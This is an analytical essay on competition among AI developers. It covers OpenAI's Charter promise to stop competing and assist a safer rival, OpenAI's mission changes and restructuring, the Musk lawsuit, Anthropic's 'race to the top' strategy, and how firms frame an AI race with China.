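The trigger is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a rival's chance of building AGI or to its chance of building AGI before OpenAI does. Suppose OpenAI and one rival each have a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, independently of each other, and are equally likely to be first. The rival then has a better-than-even chance of success. But there is a 16 per cent chance that both fail, and the two companies split the remaining 84 per cent equally, so the rival has only a 42 per cent chance of finishing first. OpenAI would have to stop competing under the first reading but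 not the second.

Both readings have problems. On the first, two companies that had both made this promise might each have to stop and help the other. On the second, OpenAI could keep racing when it and a rival were nearly tied, which is when a leader has the most reason to cut precautions to stay ahead. OpenAI also wrote only that a typical condition "might be" this one, so it could choose another.

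Directly after the clause, OpenAI says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The two commitments are compatible, since a company can try to lead and still agree to give way if someone trustworthy gets ahead. But trying to lead makes giving way harder, because it requires investors, who expect a return on the lead they paid for, and researchers, many of whom joined to build AGI themselves.

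OpenAI had little to lose when it made the promise. It was a small laboratory living on donations, the race might have been decades from its end, and OpenAI would interpret the terms itself. An insincere company could have made the same promise. By April 2026, when *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) put OpenAI's valuation on a par with Anthropic's $800 billion, keeping the promise would have been extremely expensive. Reaffirming it with a clear test and an independent judge would therefore have been better evidence that OpenAI meant it. OpenAI has instead added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

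### The mission in OpenAI's tax returns

A US charity describes its mission each year in its tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether the charity still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's wording for every year from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax years | Purpose | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Safety |
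|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole" | Yes | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2018–19 | Same, but no longer promises to share plans and capabilities openly | Yes | Same |
| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | Yes | Same |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Yes | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
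| 2022–23 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes | Same |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | No | None |

The 2021 revision is the most relevant to competition. OpenAI had previously said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, and now it said it meant to build and deploy the technology itself. It had already been doing so for years, so the revision brought its tax return up to date.

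The loss of "safely" drew more attention. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that every earlier filing included the word, but of the texts the article reproduces, only those for 2022 and 2023 include it. The earlier versions referred to "safe AI technology", so the filing for 2024 was the first not to mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if their mission does not refer to it. Gioino quotes OpenAI's response that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

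The Charter partly supports OpenAI, because its 2018 mission sentence is almost identical to the 2024 tax wording. OpenAI therefore did not invent the short version for its restructuring. The older wording also did not specify how long to test a model. The missing words about financial return are harder to explain as a style change. OpenAI dropped them from its tax filing for the year it raised $6.6 billion. By Gioino's account, that money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company.

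### The conditions on the 2025 restructuring

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under its non-profit and capped what investors could earn. In 2024 it proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of this arm and turn it into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed it to change the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that the non-profit would control the new company after all and own a large share of it.

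Ebrahim, in an article for The Fletcher School, argues that the main goal was to attract more private investment "in the race for AI dominance". He notes that the non-profit ended up with 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft with 27 per cent, and concludes that the non-profit's board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. This confuses ownership with voting power. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of stock. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, made a better objection when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business.

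The attorneys general tried to make that control concrete. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the non-profit can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. If a rival's launch tempted managers to release a model early, the committee could stop them. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that it would, but its power is much more definite than anything in the stop-and-assist clause. But that power doesn't extend to helping a rival, and the conditions mention halting releases, which is narrower than halting the race to train better models.

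The conditions also cover the Charter. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware secured a commitment that the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter and described it as containing the principles the company will use. Neither document singles out the promise to stop competing, but that promise is part of the Charter's principle on long-term safety.

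### Did the 2026 Principles replace the Charter?

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mentions neither the stop-and-assist promise nor the Charter.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Same |
| A trustworthy rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist | No promise |
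| OpenAI's own capabilities | Must be at the cutting edge | Huge purchases of computing power, to make AI cheap and widespread |
| Concentrated power | Avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | Put AI in the hands of as many people as possible |
| Duty | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | No equivalent |
| Permanence | Will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | Positions will change as OpenAI learns more |

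The passage closest to the old promise is under "resilience". Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the clause in one respect, because it does not depend on a rival being ahead or sharing OpenAI's values. But it is a forecast that doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration, and OpenAI could collaborate in this way while still competing.

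Desmarais compared the two documents and reported that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) made a similar comparison and described a shift from long-term risks to present-day economics and politics, but did not discuss the clause. Desmarais was right that the Principles do not contain the promise, but the Charter still contained it two months later. A copy of the Charter page stored on June 24, 2026 has the full clause, and OpenAI still introduces the document there as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". Three weeks before that copy was stored, however, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that its work "is guided by five core principles", which were Altman's five.

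OpenAI had two sets of principles in force at once, and its agreements with the states refer to the older one, the Charter. The California memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't end it by publishing a newer list. A San Francisco court can hear disputes about it. As far as the public record shows, the Charter still applies, and reports that OpenAI dropped the promise are overstated.

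This protection is weak, though. OpenAI's non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission, who controls it or where its headquarters are, but the list does not include changes to the Charter. OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter "as published at" a web address, and a court might have to decide whether that means the text of October 2025 or whatever the page contains later. Even if the text is fixed, OpenAI still decides whether a rival qualifies.

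Altman promised in the Principles to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". By that standard, he should have said whether OpenAI still stands by the clause, but he did not.

A different AGI clause, easily confused with this one, ended that week. For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. In a post of April 27, Willison (2026) noted that this provision appeared to have ended that day. It concerned who could sell the technology, not whether OpenAI would help a rival.

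### Musk v. OpenAI

A trial that began in the same weeks might have settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity he had funded into a business, and that Microsoft had helped them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion in "ill-gotten gains". His claims concerned OpenAI's money and structure, not the stop-and-assist clause.

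Musk could cite the founding announcement and his own donations, while OpenAI could cite the emails in which he had asked for billions and backed a for-profit company, provided that he ran it. Its lawyers told the court that his donations carried no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). In 2015 the founders had presented freedom from financial pressure as an advantage. The cost of the research rose enormously over the next eleven years, so the founders and the lawyers could both have been sincere.

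The deciding issue was instead whether Musk had sued in time. OpenAI argued that he had sued too late, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its caps on profit. Daily Journal reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. The cut-off dates for the three counts ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to The American Bazaar.

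On May 18, 2026, after about three weeks of trial in Oakland, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. The jury also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

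Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". He was right that it left his central accusation undecided, so OpenAI cannot cite the verdict as proof that it kept to its mission. But the finding still weakens his account, because it means the jury thought the events he complained about were too old when he sued. That fits the claim by OpenAI's founders, reported by PBS, that he had known of their plans all along. The dismissal also removed the threat that a court would undo the restructuring.

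Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. News organisations had reported no decision by early December 2026. Because the jury never considered the merits, a successful appeal would probably lead to further proceedings and would not by itself show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

### Should OpenAI already have stepped aside?

Some critics think the clause should already have taken effect. In *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, the blogger skandium argues that Anthropic is exactly the kind of project the Charter describes, so OpenAI should stop competing with it. The post cites Anthropic's safety-focused culture and its "Constitutional AI" method, which trains models using a written list of principles.

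Anthropic could reasonably be called "safety-conscious", but whether it is "value-aligned" depends on whose values count and who judges. Altman has publicly mocked Anthropic's Mythos warning and its advertising. Those remarks don't assess its safety work, but they suggest that OpenAI is poorly placed to be the only judge of Anthropic's character. Google DeepMind might also qualify, given Hassabis's conditional support for a pause, although OpenAI's founders started their laboratory partly to stop him from winning. If both companies qualified, OpenAI would have to choose which one to help, and the clause includes no criterion for choosing between them.

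The argument is weaker on timing. Someone would have to show that Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years and is on course to do so before OpenAI. The Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is a much wider test than beating them at programming or mathematics. The lead among these companies has also changed often. Google, for example, led briefly with Gemini 3.

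For these reasons, skandium's argument does not show that OpenAI has broken its promise. A critic would need evidence that OpenAI's leaders kept competing even though they thought a suitable rival had crossed the threshold. The argument gets stronger as AGI gets closer, at least if the rival's chance of success is what counts, because more than one company could then pass the two-year test.

A fairer criticism is that OpenAI left the promise in a form that nobody could carry out quickly. "Assisting" could mean lending researchers, sharing safety methods, giving up computing power or handing over model weights, which differ greatly in cost and danger. The rival would have to accept the help, and competition lawyers would have to examine any deal in which two leading firms agreed to stop competing. OpenAI said in 2018 that it would work out such specifics in each case, but if the promise is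 triggered when AGI is two years away, there may not be much time to start from nothing.

OpenAI has a defence for moving away from the clause. Altman writes in the Principles that the company has to update its positions as it learns, and gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI was nervous about releasing. He now calls that worry misplaced, and says it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in stages so that society can adapt to each one. The clause reflects an earlier view, in which one project gets close to AGI and the others can tell. If AI arrives gradually through many products from many companies, it is less clear when anyone should stop competing or whom they should help.

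Altman's worry about concentrated power gives him a second argument against the clause, because if the two leading laboratories joined forces, they would hold more power together than either held alone. In an April 2026 blog post quoted by Desmarais, he wrote that the answer to the "ring of power" was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". The objection is a real one, and Altman would do better to make it openly. OpenAI knew of the danger in 2018, since it promised in the same Charter not to concentrate power unduly, but it evidently thought a reckless race at the end would be worse. Later in 2026 OpenAI also supported pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, which could allow more time for safety work without requiring any company to stop competing.

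These arguments could justify replacing the promise with a better one, but they do not explain why OpenAI still publishes the old promise while telling policymakers that a list without it guides the company's work. California's attorney general could ask, because the memorandum requires senior members of the company to be available to meet that office every quarter and requires OpenAI to give it timely information about progress toward the mission.

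## Why does Anthropic say a safety mission requires it to compete?

Anthropic's leaders argue that a company worried about AI can do more good by building it than by staying out. They reason that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, that useful safety research needs very capable models, that selling models pays for the research and for the next model, and that a careful leading company can make its rivals more careful too. Sam Altman had also reasoned in 2015 that AI was coming anyway, and Anthropic added the claim about influencing rivals.

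There is fair evidence that rivals copied some of Anthropic's safety practices. But the best-documented case happened when Anthropic was not the leader, so it better supports staying close to the frontier than leading.

### Near the frontier, without speeding it up

Anthropic explained its early reasoning in a March 2023 essay, *Core views on AI safety*. The company thought that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade or so, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. It feared that competition would lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. It said it might prefer the transition to powerful AI to take centuries, but it planned for the faster transition it expected.

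Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research on large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems with near-human abilities. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their answers. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it.

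Anthropic admitted that this left it with "a difficult trade-off", because safety research on powerful models could also speed up the release of dangerous ones. It chose not to publish most of its capabilities research (work that makes models generally better at tasks), "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

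That decision probably lost Anthropic a head start and gave the world little extra time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT later in 2022, and Google hurried to respond. The episode supports the premise that AI was coming anyway, at least by then.

However, the research argument for competing does not require Anthropic to be first. Anthropic did not want careful researchers to work only with systems "far behind the frontier". A laboratory a few months behind the leader could do nearly all of the research Anthropic described. The exception is finding out whether the newest models are dangerous, which the leader can do sooner.

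Anthropic wrote little in 2023 about money, or about why rivals would follow its example. It did suggest that if safety research made models more useful, other developers would have a reason to invest in it. In notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive. He pointed out that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that the company had not explained why they would resist. He also asked why other laboratories would take any notice of its safety work.

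### Commercial success joins the mission

By January 2026, revenue was central to Anthropic's argument for competing. That month the company published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and character it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier. They add that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, "which, in turn, is central to our mission". Revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

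Each step is plausible, but together they form a loop. Frontier models earn revenue, the revenue pays for the next model, and that model protects the revenue. The reasoning doesn't specify how much revenue Anthropic needs, so a manager could use it to defend almost any launch as good for the mission.

Later in the document, which they wrote mainly for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith concede that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure". They acknowledge that competition and lack of time shape how Anthropic treats both Claude and the rest of the world. They still accept full responsibility for the company's choices, and apologise to Claude for any unnecessary burdens it bears, in case it is the kind of being that can be wronged. They give no example there of a choice Anthropic would have made differently without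 competitors.

In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) described a "middle way" between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly fast. Anthropic would show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and so get AI companies to compete on safety.

In the same essay, he argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. This contrast supports Anthropic's original decision to work with larger models. It also weakens the case for hurrying towards the next one, because by his account researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models.

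### What Amodei means by a race to the top

The fullest statement of the argument is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). Amodei used "race to the top" to mean that Anthropic would show that responsible practices were possible, and market forces would then push other companies to adopt them. He rejected the idea that the phrase means building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Rivals could use the safety methods Anthropic published, and its detailed risk reports would help the public and governments oversee the industry.

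He wrote most about recruitment. Many candidates, he said, join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he reported, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said so. He sees a similar effect, less often, with customers and the media.

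Unlike appeals to conscience, this mechanism could work even on a rival that does not care about safety. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a large enough penalty for rushing made being careful the better choice, and losing recruits could be that penalty. But the penalty has to grow with the reward for winning. A developer that expects to reach AGI next year, and to win permanently, might accept losing a few researchers.

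Amodei also acknowledged "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can pull the others upwards more strongly, he said, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Few heads of AI companies have admitted this influence so plainly, although he was describing leadership in general and did not name an Anthropic launch that had sped up a rival.

### Adding up the two effects

Whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on which of these effects is larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent if Anthropic stays out of the race, and that its entry adds 2 percentage points because rivals hurry to keep up.

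| Anthropic's choice | Added by acceleration | Removed by influence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Enter, with strong influence | 2 | 3 | 9% |
| Enter, with weak influence | 2 | 1 | 11% |

Anthropic's existence is good for safety in the middle row and bad for it in the last row, even though its intentions and the quality of its own safeguards are the same in both. Two honest people could disagree about whether Anthropic should exist because one thinks its example is worth 3 points and the other thinks it is worth 1. Nobody has measured either effect.

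The example also shows why an argument that any founder can make is dangerous. Suppose three founders each believe that their company would remove 3 points of risk, but each overestimates by 2. Each expects to lower the risk by 1 point overall but instead raises it by 1. If the effects simply add up, the three companies together raise the risk from 10 to 13 per cent.

### Which practices did rivals copy?

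Safety frameworks are the best evidence that the race to the top works. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. By early 2026, 11 other companies had one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. That resemblance is better evidence than the timing, because companies working separately would probably have produced less similar frameworks.

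Philipp Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that the similarity between the companies' frameworks does not prove that Anthropic caused the others to adopt them, because all these companies faced the same regulatory pressure. The dates offer some support for his argument. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such policies.

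Both explanations can be true. Anthropic credits the early frameworks with helping to shape rules in California, New York and the European Union, and so do Williams and Freund. Governments may have asked for frameworks partly because Anthropic had shown what one looked like. If so, a company that was only satisfying a government was still indirectly following Anthropic.

Even some of Anthropic's critics think it has influenced its competitors' safety practices. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic has probably made some competitors' practices better than they would otherwise have been. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, lists the effect on OpenAI and DeepMind among the policy's good results. These are informed opinions, but minutes or emails in which staff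 at OpenAI or Google gave Anthropic's example as a reason for their own safety practices would be much stronger evidence.

Filters against biological weapons are a second likely success. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, to block dangerous material. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since built similar classifiers, but does not name them.

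Other practices have spread less well. Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised regular Risk Reports that estimate the overall danger from its models and explain why it went ahead with them. Only weeks later, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way, though rivals had had little time to respond. Amodei also cites Anthropic's support for export controls on chips to China as one of its costly choices, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observes that OpenAI was ceasing to support such controls.

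Rivals can also copy a company that weakens its safety commitments. When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They were more pleased that Anthropic had promised to try to match any rival's safeguard that proved more effective at a similar cost. That promise fits a race to the top well, because it commits Anthropic to following rivals' good examples as well as setting its own.

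The recruitment channel has the weakest support. Amodei is the only witness, he does not identify X or the companies, and a company can become "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good, but suspects that it can mislead rivals. Candidates have to seem a good cultural fit to get a job at Anthropic, so they may say they care about X when they came for other reasons. A rival that hears this would overestimate how much X matters to recruits. Turning down a job is good evidence of what a candidate prefers overall because the candidate gives something up, but the reason they state afterwards is weaker evidence, especially if their new boss asked them to give it.

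### Did Anthropic also speed its rivals up?

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, left in 2026 partly over this question. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. By this account, the company eventually came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by advancing the frontier and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. Chinese developers also gained by training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

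Zarkesh was not there for the early stages, but this account of them matches what Anthropic wrote in 2023. The rest is one former employee's fairly generous view. Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for its safety precedents and recent sacrifices, and believes Amodei cares immensely about the world.

In an April 2026 memo, Sergey Brin urged Google's engineers to catch up in the kind of work where Anthropic led. The memo supports the accusation, and it is at least as direct as any public evidence that Anthropic improved a rival's safety practices. It doesn't show how much faster Google moved as a result, or whether Google would have tried as hard to catch up with OpenAI if Anthropic had not existed.

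### Leading or following closely

In September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, most people in the field considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the strongest model on the market. The policy, which has spread more successfully than any of Anthropic's other ideas, therefore caught on while the company was behind. This weakens the argument that Anthropic has to lead to have influence.

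One of Mowshowitz's main objections is that Anthropic might have most of the influence it wants from second or joint first place. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and is drawing its rivals into both races, which would not be worthwhile if it didn't need to lead. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but "just doesn't work quite as powerfully".

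Anthropic has sometimes been less measured. After the White House announced an accord on superintelligence in 2026, the company said that "you can't do safety from second place". That October, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the remark in a list of nine criticisms. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better. But he wrote that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier.

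These statements are compatible if a developer loses little influence by being just behind the leader but much more by falling further back. In that case, following closely may be the better policy. Suppose, as before, that leading adds 2 points of risk and removes 3, for a total of 9 per cent. If a close second adds 1 point and removes 2.5, the total is 8.5 per cent, and Anthropic should let someone else lead. If a close second removes only 1.5 points, the total is 9.5 per cent, and leading is better.

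Mowshowitz's case is weak here because a close second also puts pressure on the leader, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Dropping from first to second might therefore reduce the acceleration very little.

Another reason to lead would be to get far enough ahead of rivals to have time for safety work. CA23 argues that Anthropic is really doing this, by racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pausing there to work on safety, and then continuing. Only a leader could follow such a plan. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month, which would not leave time for much research. Amodei describes his strategy quite differently, so CA23's account is an inference from the company's conduct.

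### Is the top high enough?

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate". Amodei believes that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz calls this a belief in operational excellence, and thinks Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if the belief is true. If controlling superintelligent AI is much harder than Amodei believes, rivals could copy all of Anthropic's practices and remain almost as dangerous. In the invented example, influence would then remove very little risk, while acceleration would still add 2 points.

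In 2023, Anthropic described pessimistic scenarios in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and said its role would then be to sound the alarm. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But Anthropic had warned that signs of such scenarios might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that the world might look fine until very powerful systems existed. The promise has the same weakness as OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, because the company itself decides whether the condition has been met.

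### What has Anthropic given up?

Amodei says that Anthropic's record validates the strategy, and that at many points it has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In his earlier reply to Calvin, he said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control, two examples that Constantin (2026) picks out in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*. Amodei also cited Anthropic's strict safeguards against biological weapons and its support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular.

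These decisions are better evidence of sincerity than any essay. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making them, and he does not think any was a disguised scheme. But he thinks other considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't see. Amodei did not quantify the losses in the essay, so outsiders cannot compare them with what Anthropic gained by competing.

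Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip design team, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. They probably were ordinary for a frontier developer, but acceleration comes mainly from ordinary business. A company can make real sacrifices for safety and still add more risk through its everyday spending than those sacrifices remove.

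### The need for worse rivals

Anthropic's argument also assumes that its competitors are less careful than it is, because otherwise letting them lead would do little harm. But it assumes they still care enough about recruits, customers or reputation to copy Anthropic's good practices.

Zarkesh thinks this gives the company a reason to keep a low opinion of its rivals, especially OpenAI, because the more charitably Anthropic's staff see their competitors, the harder it is to justify their own part in the race. Zarkesh fully recognised this motivated reasoning only after leaving, and fears it will make Anthropic slow to trust others in any agreement on the pace of development. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) describes a commercial version of the same problem, arguing that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to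 favour its business aggressively.

Neither criticism shows that Anthropic is wrong about its rivals, since people can have a motive for believing something true. But the motive is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to judge how careful its competitors are.

Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, is unsure whether building a dangerous technology can be right for someone who expects to do it more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he argues, writing as So8res (2026), that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Anthropic partly accepts his premise, since it told Claude that a wiser civilization would put less commercial pressure on AI development. By Soares's standard, Anthropic must work to reduce that pressure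 for everyone, even where doing so means losing the lead.

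## How do developers describe a race between nations?

American developers tell their government that the United States is in a race with China and must win it. Most of what they ask for on that basis would also help their businesses. Chinese developers also say they want to build AGI, but they talk more about scarce chips and how far behind they are than about winning a national race. The evidence that China's government is racing to AGI is weak. An American lead could make AI safer if the leading companies used it for safety work, but competition among those companies makes that difficult.

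"The AI race with China" can mean either of two contests. In testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) distinguished a race for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage from a race to superintelligence. Countries have competed for the first kind of advantage for centuries, and a country can survive finishing second. The race to superintelligence might have only one winner, or none if nobody can control what they build. Developers often switch between the two races within a page, although evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

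### Three submissions to the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan meant to sustain America's "global AI dominance". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied in March.

OpenAI portrayed China as more of a threat than any other developer did. Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He said that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January, was at best on par with several American models, but that it showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking.

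Lehane then listed four Chinese advantages. Two came from the Chinese state, which can marshal resources quickly and finances infrastructure abroad through the Belt and Road programme. The other two came from laws and bills outside China that OpenAI disliked. American states were considering AI bills that would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and some democracies did not clearly protect the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

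OpenAI wanted Congress to exempt companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership from state rules on the security of frontier models. It also wanted the government to defend fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unrestricted access to data and American ones lack fair use.

His copyright argument is partly sensible, because stopping American companies from copying books protects authors less if Chinese developers will copy them anyway. But American companies could still use the books by paying for licences. OpenAI was already defending itself against copyright suits by authors and The New York Times, and would have wanted protection from them even if China had no AI industry.

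Google was calmer about China but asked for much the same legal changes. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) said that America's lead was "not assured" and that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It brought up China in a passage on patents, noting that US patent grants to Chinese holders had grown by over 30 per cent in a year. It asked for an easier way to challenge mistakenly granted patents.

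Anthropic (2025) saw danger in the technology itself as well as in China. It expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious, but it conceded that R1 had no capabilities that directly threatened national security. It asked the government to build the capacity to test powerful models, foreign or domestic, and said developers like itself should have to run such tests if evidence of critical risks emerged.

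The companies disagreed most about chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers by how many advanced American chips they could buy. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compares the companies' positions on the rule and on other subjects. The table combines that comparison with the companies' submissions.

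| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A Communist Party set on overtaking America by 2030 | Dangerous capabilities, theft of models, and China's dual-use AI | A global competition that America could lose |
| State AI laws | Pre-empt rules on frontier model security | No request in Meyer's comparison | Pre-empt laws on frontier models |
| Copyright | Protect training as fair use | No request in Meyer's comparison | Keep fair use and exceptions for data mining |
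| Chip exports | More countries in the top tier, with no caps | Tighter limits on the middle tier; block the H20 chip from China | Lighter rules for American cloud companies |
| Energy | Faster permits, a national transmission programme | 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Permit and transmission reform |
| Testing by government | Voluntary | Build capacity now, perhaps require tests later | Industry standards and tailored protocols |

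Each company's position on chips suited its business. Google rents computing power around the world, and it objected that the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to sell to as many countries as possible, and when Lehane discussed foreign policy, he used a sales term, "Total Addressable Market", for the whole world except China and its few allies. Anthropic sold no chips and had less to lose from tighter controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

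Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI as acting mainly to get there before others, and say it gives a country two priorities: avoiding rules that slow its own developers, and slowing its competitors. In these requests, OpenAI asked for both, while Google concentrated on the first. Anthropic pressed hardest for the second and was willing to accept some rules for itself, but its request for 50 gigawatts would also have sped up American development. Two years earlier, the company had said it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities.

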